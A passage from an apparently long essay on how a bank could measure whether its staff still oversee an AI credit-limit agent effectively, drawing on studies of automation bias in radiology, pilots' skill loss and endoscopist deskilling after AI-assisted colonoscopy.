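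Planting errors also changes the behaviour the examiner is trying to measure, because a reviewer who has just come across three planted errors expects a fourth. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that giving radiologists a list with more cancers than usual may change how readily they call something suspicious. The bank should keep planted errors rare and plant them at the same rate every quarter. If its main aim is to catch more mistakes, a second reviewer may do just as well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

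### Radiologists and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of it in medicine. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard reporting system for breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

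| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns. The gap therefore measures how far the suggestions swayed the radiologists. If, as seems likely, the correct suggestions helped them, the gap overstates how much worse they did with incorrect suggestions than they would have done alone.

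The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, which let them control which ones were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but can't show how large the effect is in a clinic, where AI makes fewer errors and patients depend on the result. The bias could be smaller there because people take more care when a patient might be harmed, or larger because someone who rarely sees the system fail has less reason to check it.

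An effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in ordinary performance figures. If the advice were wrong in one case out of 50, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 79.7% + 0.02 × 19.8% = 78.5%, only 1.2 points below the 79.7% they achieved with correct advice.

### Later tests with real systems

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI system and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

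The readers were less easily misled when the AI marked something harmless. In 14 healthy cases with false prompts, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think that readers may dismiss false prompts, and they advise developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. The bank's equivalent of a missed cancer is a customer in trouble whose limit the agent leaves unchanged. An examiner who planted only wrongful cuts would not find out whether the head of lending notices such customers.

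Everyone read the cases without AI first, so some of the change might come from reading them a second time. The researchers also chose unusually hard cases, as the 21% shows.

Experience seems to help, though studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

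The credit-limit agent gives its advice in writing, so a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is closer to the bank's situation. They gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The loss on the three cases with errors was probably about twice that difference, since the other three were the same for everyone. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but a bank shouldn't assume that a course will be enough.

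All these experiments tested people who could see the AI's advice, so they did not measure whether doctors also lose skill that they would need without it.

### Accountability and checking

Research on automation bias began with aviation. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) distinguish commission errors, in which people wrongly follow an automated instruction, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't alert them. They had students and commercial pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was correct and made fewer errors.

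Holding the bank's lenders accountable may not help. In a paper on pilots of computerised airliners, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Only when they looked back through the data did they find that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more. Conscientious pilots may simply feel more accountable and also check more. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable could help reduce automation bias. That may be right, but a policy that names the head of lending as the responsible person may not create that feeling.

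When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signals that had never appeared. An examiner who wants to know whether the head of lending opened a customer's income records should therefore check the system's log instead of asking.

### Telling caution from lost understanding

If the head of lending catches 80% of planted errors in spring and 60% in autumn, they may understand the decisions less well, or they may only have become more reluctant to object. The examiner can use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations if they also record how often the manager objects to correct decisions.

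The theory assumes that each decision gives the reviewer some sense that something is wrong. The feeling is stronger on average for wrong decisions, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever it passes a certain threshold. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for wrong and right decisions, in standard deviations:

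*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The threshold, *c*, is −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], and a higher *c* means more reluctance to object.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 |
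| Threshold (*c*) | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The head of lending catches a quarter fewer errors in autumn but is just as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Perhaps the board complained about too many overrides, which made the head of lending more reluctant to object. Further training on how the agent works would not fix that, but saying that objections are welcome might.

Taib and colleagues' results may partly reflect the same thing. When their readers used AI, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed and also raised fewer false alarms over harmless prompts. Both would happen if the readers had become less willing in general to call women back.

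The calculation assumes that the feeling varies equally for right and wrong decisions, and it needs a lot of data. If the bank plants 20 errors a quarter, a fall from 16 catches to 12 could easily be luck, but if it plants 100, a fall from 80 to 60 almost certainly wouldn't be. To get a false-alarm rate, the bank also needs decisions it knows were right, which outside lenders could identify by checking a sample.

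### Why the override rate misleads

Counting overrides is much cheaper than planting errors, since the approval system already records every one. But the count depends on the agent as much as on the reviewer. Suppose the agent's errors fall from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 decisions, while the head of lending still catches 80% of them and still wrongly objects to 10% of correct decisions:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Old agent | New agent |
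|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 100 | 20 |
| Correct overrides | 80 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong overrides | 90 | 98 |
| All overrides | 170 | 114 |

Correct overrides fall by four-fifths even though the head of lending catches errors as reliably as before and fewer errors get through. A reviewer who caught only 16% of the old agent's errors would also make sixteen correct overrides. Assuming that the catch rate stays at 80% is also optimistic, because people often miss rare targets.

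With the new agent, wrong overrides outnumber correct ones by about six to one. If the head of lending became as cautious as in the autumn example, they would miss eight errors instead of four but make about 29 wrong overrides instead of 98. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. An override that merely sends the case for a second look does little harm, while a wrongful cut can do a customer real harm.

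An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) says that this could reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. Answering those questions would require at least some measure of how often the recommendations were right. Sánchez adds that a low override rate may mean that the cases were simple or that staff had no real opportunity to disagree, while a high rate may mean that they were tired of alerts. He recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits and never using them alone to judge performance.

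A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate halves in a month while the agent and the customers stay the same, the reviewers or their instructions have probably changed.

### Planting errors in live decisions

When a screener misses a fictional gun, nobody is in danger from it. But if the head of lending approved a planted cut and it took effect, a real customer might find her card declined at a pharmacy. The bank would need to prevent this:

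1. The examiner copies a real file, changes the name and other identifying details, and has two outside lenders agree on the right decision.
2. A test copy of the agent produces the wrong decision, which joins the approval queue.
3. The head of lending approves or rejects it. The system blocks the change from reaching any account and immediately reveals that the error was planted.
4. Someone outside the lending department checks every day that no planted decision has affected a customer.

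The bank must also keep planted cases out of its lending statistics and any data it uses to train the agent. The cases also take a little of the reviewers' time. A department that examines 120 cuts a day could include two planted errors and collect about 40 results a month. That would be enough to track the department's performance from quarter to quarter, but probably not each lender's.

Planting errors deceives staff, but the bank can reduce the deception by announcing that it plants errors, without saying when, and by explaining what it will do with the results. The EDPS document recommends simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions, with TIP as an example, but warns against making those people scapegoats when a system fails. Punishing lenders for every miss would also distort the results, because their safest response would be to object to almost everything, which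 would raise their hit rate and leave real customers waiting. It seems fairer to give more training to people who miss a lot, as airports do.

A bank that can't guarantee the third step should use practice files outside the live queue. The scores would then show what reviewers are able to catch rather than how they normally work, as with an announced probe.

### Catching an error without understanding it

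People can catch an error for reasons that have little to do with understanding the decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light may well be good for patients, but a doctor who looks again because of a red light hasn't necessarily understood what was wrong.

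Other people understand the problem and follow the AI anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. The EDPS document describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, in which people were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't. They tended to put their employer's interests first, so a lender who approves an unfair cut may know that it is unfair.

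The examiner can learn more by asking the head of lending what was wrong with each planted error they reject. Suppose they reject the cut for the customer on parental leave because "$5,000 is a lot to take off someone for one missed payment". They have stopped a bad decision but haven't noticed that her income will recover in six weeks. If they reject eight out of ten planted errors and identify the fault in five, the bank should record both numbers.

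The examiner can hand back the two files the head of lending approved and say that each contains a mistake. If the head of lending finds it within a few minutes, they probably missed it the first time because they were rushing or not paying attention. If they still can't find it, they probably don't understand that kind of decision well enough to oversee it.

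## Skill loss among airline pilots

A lender who can't find the mistake in a credit limit cut may never have understood that kind of decision, or may have lost the ability by leaving such decisions to the agent. This loss is called deskilling, a fall in unaided performance after working with automation. Measuring it requires testing people without the automation, as aviation researchers have done with airline pilots for decades.

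### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But automation removes much of the practice both tasks require.

An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder.

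Their thinking suffers too. People struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

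Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of looking at a display where little happens. A company also usually installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, but then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator could only judge whether they seemed broadly acceptable. The head of lending is in much the same position when checking an agent that weighs hundreds of facts about each customer.

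Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. A bank whose lenders all set limits themselves before the agent arrived could have the same problem. They might do well on comprehension tests for years, and the bank would discover the loss of skill only as they retired. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

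### Recent practice and total experience

Bainbridge argued from other people's research and ran no experiment. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a doctoral thesis by Ebbatson (2009), is one of the more direct tests of her claim about practice. It studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. Each pilot flew a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer). They had to follow the radio beams of the instrument landing system towards the runway in a crosswind, then break off the landing and climb away because cloud hid the runway.

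Pilots' total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of how well they flew. Those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). They also tended to make smaller control movements, as Bainbridge would have expected of people who had kept in practice.

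This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of roughly 70 measures, 12 correlated significantly with recent practice, and about four would do so by chance. The published *p*-values also imply that Ebbatson used a two-sided test for hand-flying over a whole career but a one-sided test for recent practice, which makes a significant result easier to find. With two-sided tests for both, five correlations with recent practice would remain significant, compared with six for career-long hand-flying. But the five include the correlation with speed, while career-long hand-flying was related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately they flew.

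Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found clearer differences among 126 randomly selected airline pilots. The pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and without an autopilot or flight director. Half of the four groups flew short routes and landed often, and the others flew long routes and seldom landed. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the averages for each group:

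| Pilots | Number | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, although long-haul captains had over four times the flying hours of short-haul first officers. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted precision better than total hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school. In the later analysis, Haslbeck and colleagues compared pilots who corrected their course in similar ways. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the ideal path as the short-haul pilots.

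Some of that difference may come from the aircraft. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the A340, which is less agile and approaches the runway 17 knots faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they could not fully separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same simulator, so the aircraft can't explain the correlation with speed control. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that recent practice matters more than total experience, at least for precise flying.

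### Handling and reasoning

Pilots can fly precisely without knowing where the aircraft is or what is wrong with it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations.

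Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots also lose skills when they fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different systems. All 16 had learned to fly and navigate without these aids. Only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised navigating with the older radio equipment alone.

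The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. A few strayed from the approach path, but they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. They controlled speed less well, and surprisingly, they did worse with some automation than with almost none. While climbing away from the runway, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they followed the flight director and left the throttle to the computer, but only 2 of 32 when they flew without these aids.

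The pilots did much worse at navigation. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio equipment, but four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others mostly went wrong when they failed to check where they were and work out what to do next, which the navigation computer normally does for them.

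Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

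Nearly all of the 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but when the heading indicator failed, far fewer worked out what it was. Even a correct diagnosis didn't always help. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots identified the problem, yet half set off the stall warning at least four times, and three of them ten times or more. Almost all the pilots would have got full marks on a test that measured only whether they noticed a problem.

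The study can't show how much anyone had declined, because the pilots hadn't taken the same tests earlier in their careers. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the steering tasks, since the two can't be compared on a common scale. The copilot was working with the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real one might have caught some of the errors. The 1971 experiment measured a decline, but in people who had stopped flying. Both studies found that the thinking tasks suffered most, so the pattern is probably real, but neither shows how quickly it develops in pilots who use automation every day.

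### What pilots think about

Automation could protect these skills if pilots used the time it frees to follow the flight. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, had 18 pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 towards New York and interrupted each pilot eight times to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots could answer that they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner).

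| Thoughts about | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| Other aspects of the flight | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated | 21% | 18% |

Pilots who used more automation planned ahead more, as its designers had hoped, and their minds wandered no more than before. Their minds wandered more when things were going well, with unrelated thoughts making up 21% of answers when a pilot was on course to meet the required altitude and speed, and 7% when the pilot was missing them. The pilots chose how much automation to use, so differences between the two columns may partly reflect when they chose it. In a later study described by UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, pilots monitoring a flight without interruptions reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time, and these often led them to miss events.

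Casner and colleagues asked their 16 pilots the same question and compared the answers with the pilots' flying skill. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors when flying without the computer (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). One explanation is that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the ability to follow it. But with only 16 pilots these correlations are imprecise, and a pilot who finds it hard to concentrate might report more unrelated thoughts and fly worse without having lost any skill.

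If the same holds for lending, the head of lending will be least attentive in quarters when losses are low and the agent seems to be doing well. An examiner could interrupt a review session a few times to ask the same question, which takes seconds. The answers would show whether the head of lending is following the decisions, though not whether they understand them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was out of the cockpit.

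The copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft remained stalled until it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. According to the BEA, the crew never diagnosed the stall and so did nothing that could have ended it.

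All three pilots had the authority to act, and the two at the controls had the means, but they did not understand the aircraft's state. Such understanding is the second of the three levels that Endsley's SAGAT tests. The captain also had to make sense of an emergency that had begun in his absence, without the preparation time that Bainbridge described.

The accident doesn't prove that automation had weakened the crew's skills. They might have failed to recognise the stall even with years of hand-flying, and nobody had tested them beforehand on this combination of faults. Still, Casner and colleagues later simulated a similar airspeed failure, and most of their pilots also came close to a stall. Those pilots expected to be tested, and they flew in a simulator during the day with no lives at stake.

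### How airlines keep measuring

Airlines regularly test whether their pilots can still fly. Ebbatson's pilots had all passed an annual licence check in the simulator just before his test, but an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted. A pass shows that a pilot meets the minimum. If a bank tested its managers and recorded only passes and fails, it could miss a decline for years in those who started well above the minimum.

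A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed closely with the first on which pilots were weak (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This agreement may have depended on training and a clear scale, since Haslbeck and colleagues warn that instructors' ratings often don't agree well. Pilots also tend to fly better in a simulator test than they would in an ordinary emergency.

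Tests remain necessary because pilots can't reliably judge their own skill. For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres on instruments, without automation. The Flight Safety Foundation, which published the results, reports that the pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots thought that automation had made their manual flying worse. The two findings are compatible, because people can notice a decline and still overrate the skill they have left.

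Regular practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, which wouldn't prepare them for others. Bainbridge had warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. BEA's 41 recommendations after the Air France accident included changes to refresher training and simulators.

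Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights, which is called flight-data monitoring. Many programmes look for events, such as an aircraft exceeding a set speed. Ebbatson considered such events too coarse for tracking skill, because a pilot can become steadily less precise without crossing a limit. He combined four continuous measures of how steadily pilots flew and how they moved the controls. In 90% of cases, the result matched the examiner's judgement of who was weak.

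That is less impressive than it sounds, since rating nobody as weak would have matched the examiner about 78% of the time. The formula also missed a quarter of the weaker pilots, and Ebbatson had to test it on the same flights he used to build it. Recordings of ordinary flights also can't show much about hand-flying if the autopilot does most of the flying.

Airlines can also keep pilots in practice, and many let them switch off the automation now and then. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a "catch 22", because flying by hand adds work and the risk of straying outside the limits, but their skills decay if they never do it. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that an airline that strictly limits hand-flying comes to depend on its automation never failing. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots fly short routes as well.

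The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of Casner's pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep their instrument scanning sharp, because the flight director still shows them what to do. A lender who types in a limit after seeing the agent's suggestion gets similar practice.

### From pilots to managers

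Managers may also lose the ability to reason about a case before they lose the ability to handle it. The head of lending could still move quickly through the approval queue, quote the bank's policy and read a credit report, but become worse at noticing when two records conflict and working out which is wrong. An examiner who only watched them work would miss this decline. To test their reasoning, the examiner could ask them to set a limit unaided, using a file with no recommendation from the agent and a fault in the data, such as a bonus recorded as monthly salary. Following Casner and colleagues, the examiner would record separately whether they noticed a problem, checked another source, identified the fault and set a sensible limit.

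The bank should also record how many limits each person has set without the agent in the past month, since twenty years in lending may be a poor guide to present skill. Senior managers are at particular risk because, like the long-haul captains, they often have the least recent practice despite having the most experience. A head of lending who only approves policy and referred cases may not have set a limit from scratch for years.

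None of these studies tested managers, so they are only analogies. Lending involves almost no physical skill, so the contrast between handling and reasoning may be less sharp, and doctors who interpret scans are in some ways a closer comparison. The bank's lenders are also harder to test than pilots. Every pilot in a study can fly the same approach in the same wind, and the instruments record how far each one strays from a path that everybody agrees is right. Two good lenders may disagree about whether a customer's limit should be $3,000 or $5,000, and a default a year later doesn't prove that the higher limit was a mistake.

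The bank's archive is probably the nearest thing to a simulator. An examiner could collect anonymised old files on which outside lenders agree and divide them into sets of equal difficulty. The head of lending would work through one set unaided every six months, ideally starting before the agent arrives, to give a baseline. But this selection leaves out disputed cases, which are the most likely to reach the head of lending.

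## Skill loss among radiologists and endoscopists

Like lenders, doctors who search medical images for disease see mostly normal cases and have to notice the few that aren't. Several research teams have tested whether doctors who have worked with AI find less disease when it is off.

Most of these tests involve colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI systems analyse the live video and mark possible growths on the screen.

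### Four Polish centres

Four centres in Poland began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same endoscopists worked with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give people time to get used to it.

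The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The result can also be written as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of patients with a finding divided by the number without:

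before: 226 ÷ 569 = 0.397

after: 145 ÷ 503 = 0.288

odds ratio: 0.288 ÷ 0.397 = 0.73

Budzyń and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between endoscopists.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. Someone who looked only at the months after the system arrived would conclude that it raised detection by about three percentage points, although the rate had been higher before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that skill loss explains some of the benefit that randomised trials have reported for AI, because the doctors who work unaided in those trials may have lost skill by using AI with other patients. A bank that waited a year and then compared its lenders' work with and without the agent could overrate the agent for the same reason.

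But other things besides AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The study covered 1,382 of their colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Total workloads may not have risen, since screening had stopped, but the new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

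Patients in the second period were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate, but their median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the odds ratio, so the recorded differences explain little of the fall. The rate fell most, by 12.1 percentage points, at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%. Regression to the mean may partly explain this, but it doesn't easily explain why rates also fell at the centres where they were initially lowest.

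The size of the fall is uncertain too. With this many patients, only a change of about 4.5 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true fall were three points, a study of this size would either miss it or exaggerate it. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", a label for claims that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

### A Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and seven had done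 between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, whether or not it is an adenoma.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the small fall could easily be due to chance. Three of the six found polyps less often than before, and the other three more often.

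The inexperienced group appears to have improved, but the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between endoscopists, was only 1.03. The three who had found the fewest polyps in the first phase did 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. If all seven had kept the same individual rates, this change in who did the colonoscopies would alone have raised the group's average to 35.8%. The group had also gained about 17 more months of experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

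### Whether the two studies disagree

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that counted | Adenoma or cancer, confirmed by a laboratory | Polyp of at least 5 mm, measured by eye |
| When endoscopists worked unaided | On some days, while using AI on others | After the clinic had taken AI away |
| Colonoscopies with AI, per endoscopist | About 40 to 60 | About 180 |
| Unaided colonoscopies before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
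| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so neither study rules out an odds ratio in that range. Such a ratio would lower experienced endoscopists' detection rate from 28% of patients to between 23% and 26%. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives *p* ≈ 0.07, which is fairly weak evidence that the studies conflict.

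The Norwegian trial was large enough to detect a big loss but not a small one. Its experienced group gave it nearly a 90% chance of detecting a fall of six points, but only about one chance in three of detecting a fall of three. (These figures treat every colonoscopy as independent, which makes them slightly optimistic.)

The choice of outcome may also matter. An endoscopist who began to overlook only the smallest growths would have a lower adenoma detection rate, but their count of polyps of 5 mm or more would stay the same. The Norwegian measurements were also less exact, because endoscopists judged a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument.

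The patients also differed, since the Norwegian trial included people with inflammatory bowel disease and the Polish study excluded them. In Poland, after the AI system was introduced, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with AI, which is close to random assignment. But this reduces bias only in the comparison between days with and without AI, and the main result compares the days without AI with an earlier period.

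Pedersen and colleagues favour timing as the explanation. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once people stop using it.

A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt this. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland, but for three years. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in examinations without it, and the others showed no significant change. However, the endoscopists may have improved over three years anyway, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

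### Trainees who learned with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced staff could lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists at one Polish centre, three trained with AI and three without. All had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training.

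The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas more often, in 35.5% of patients compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to look carefully because they had to check each of the system's many false alarms. The Polish study of experienced endoscopists used the same product.

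The study included six thousand patients but compared only three AI-trained endoscopists with three others. Trainees differ widely, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists had outperformed all three of the others, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The trainees were also not randomly assigned to AI, and they had different mentors. The result is a good reason not to assume that learning with AI prevents people from gaining a skill, but it is weak evidence that AI makes better endoscopists.

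### Radiologists reading without AI

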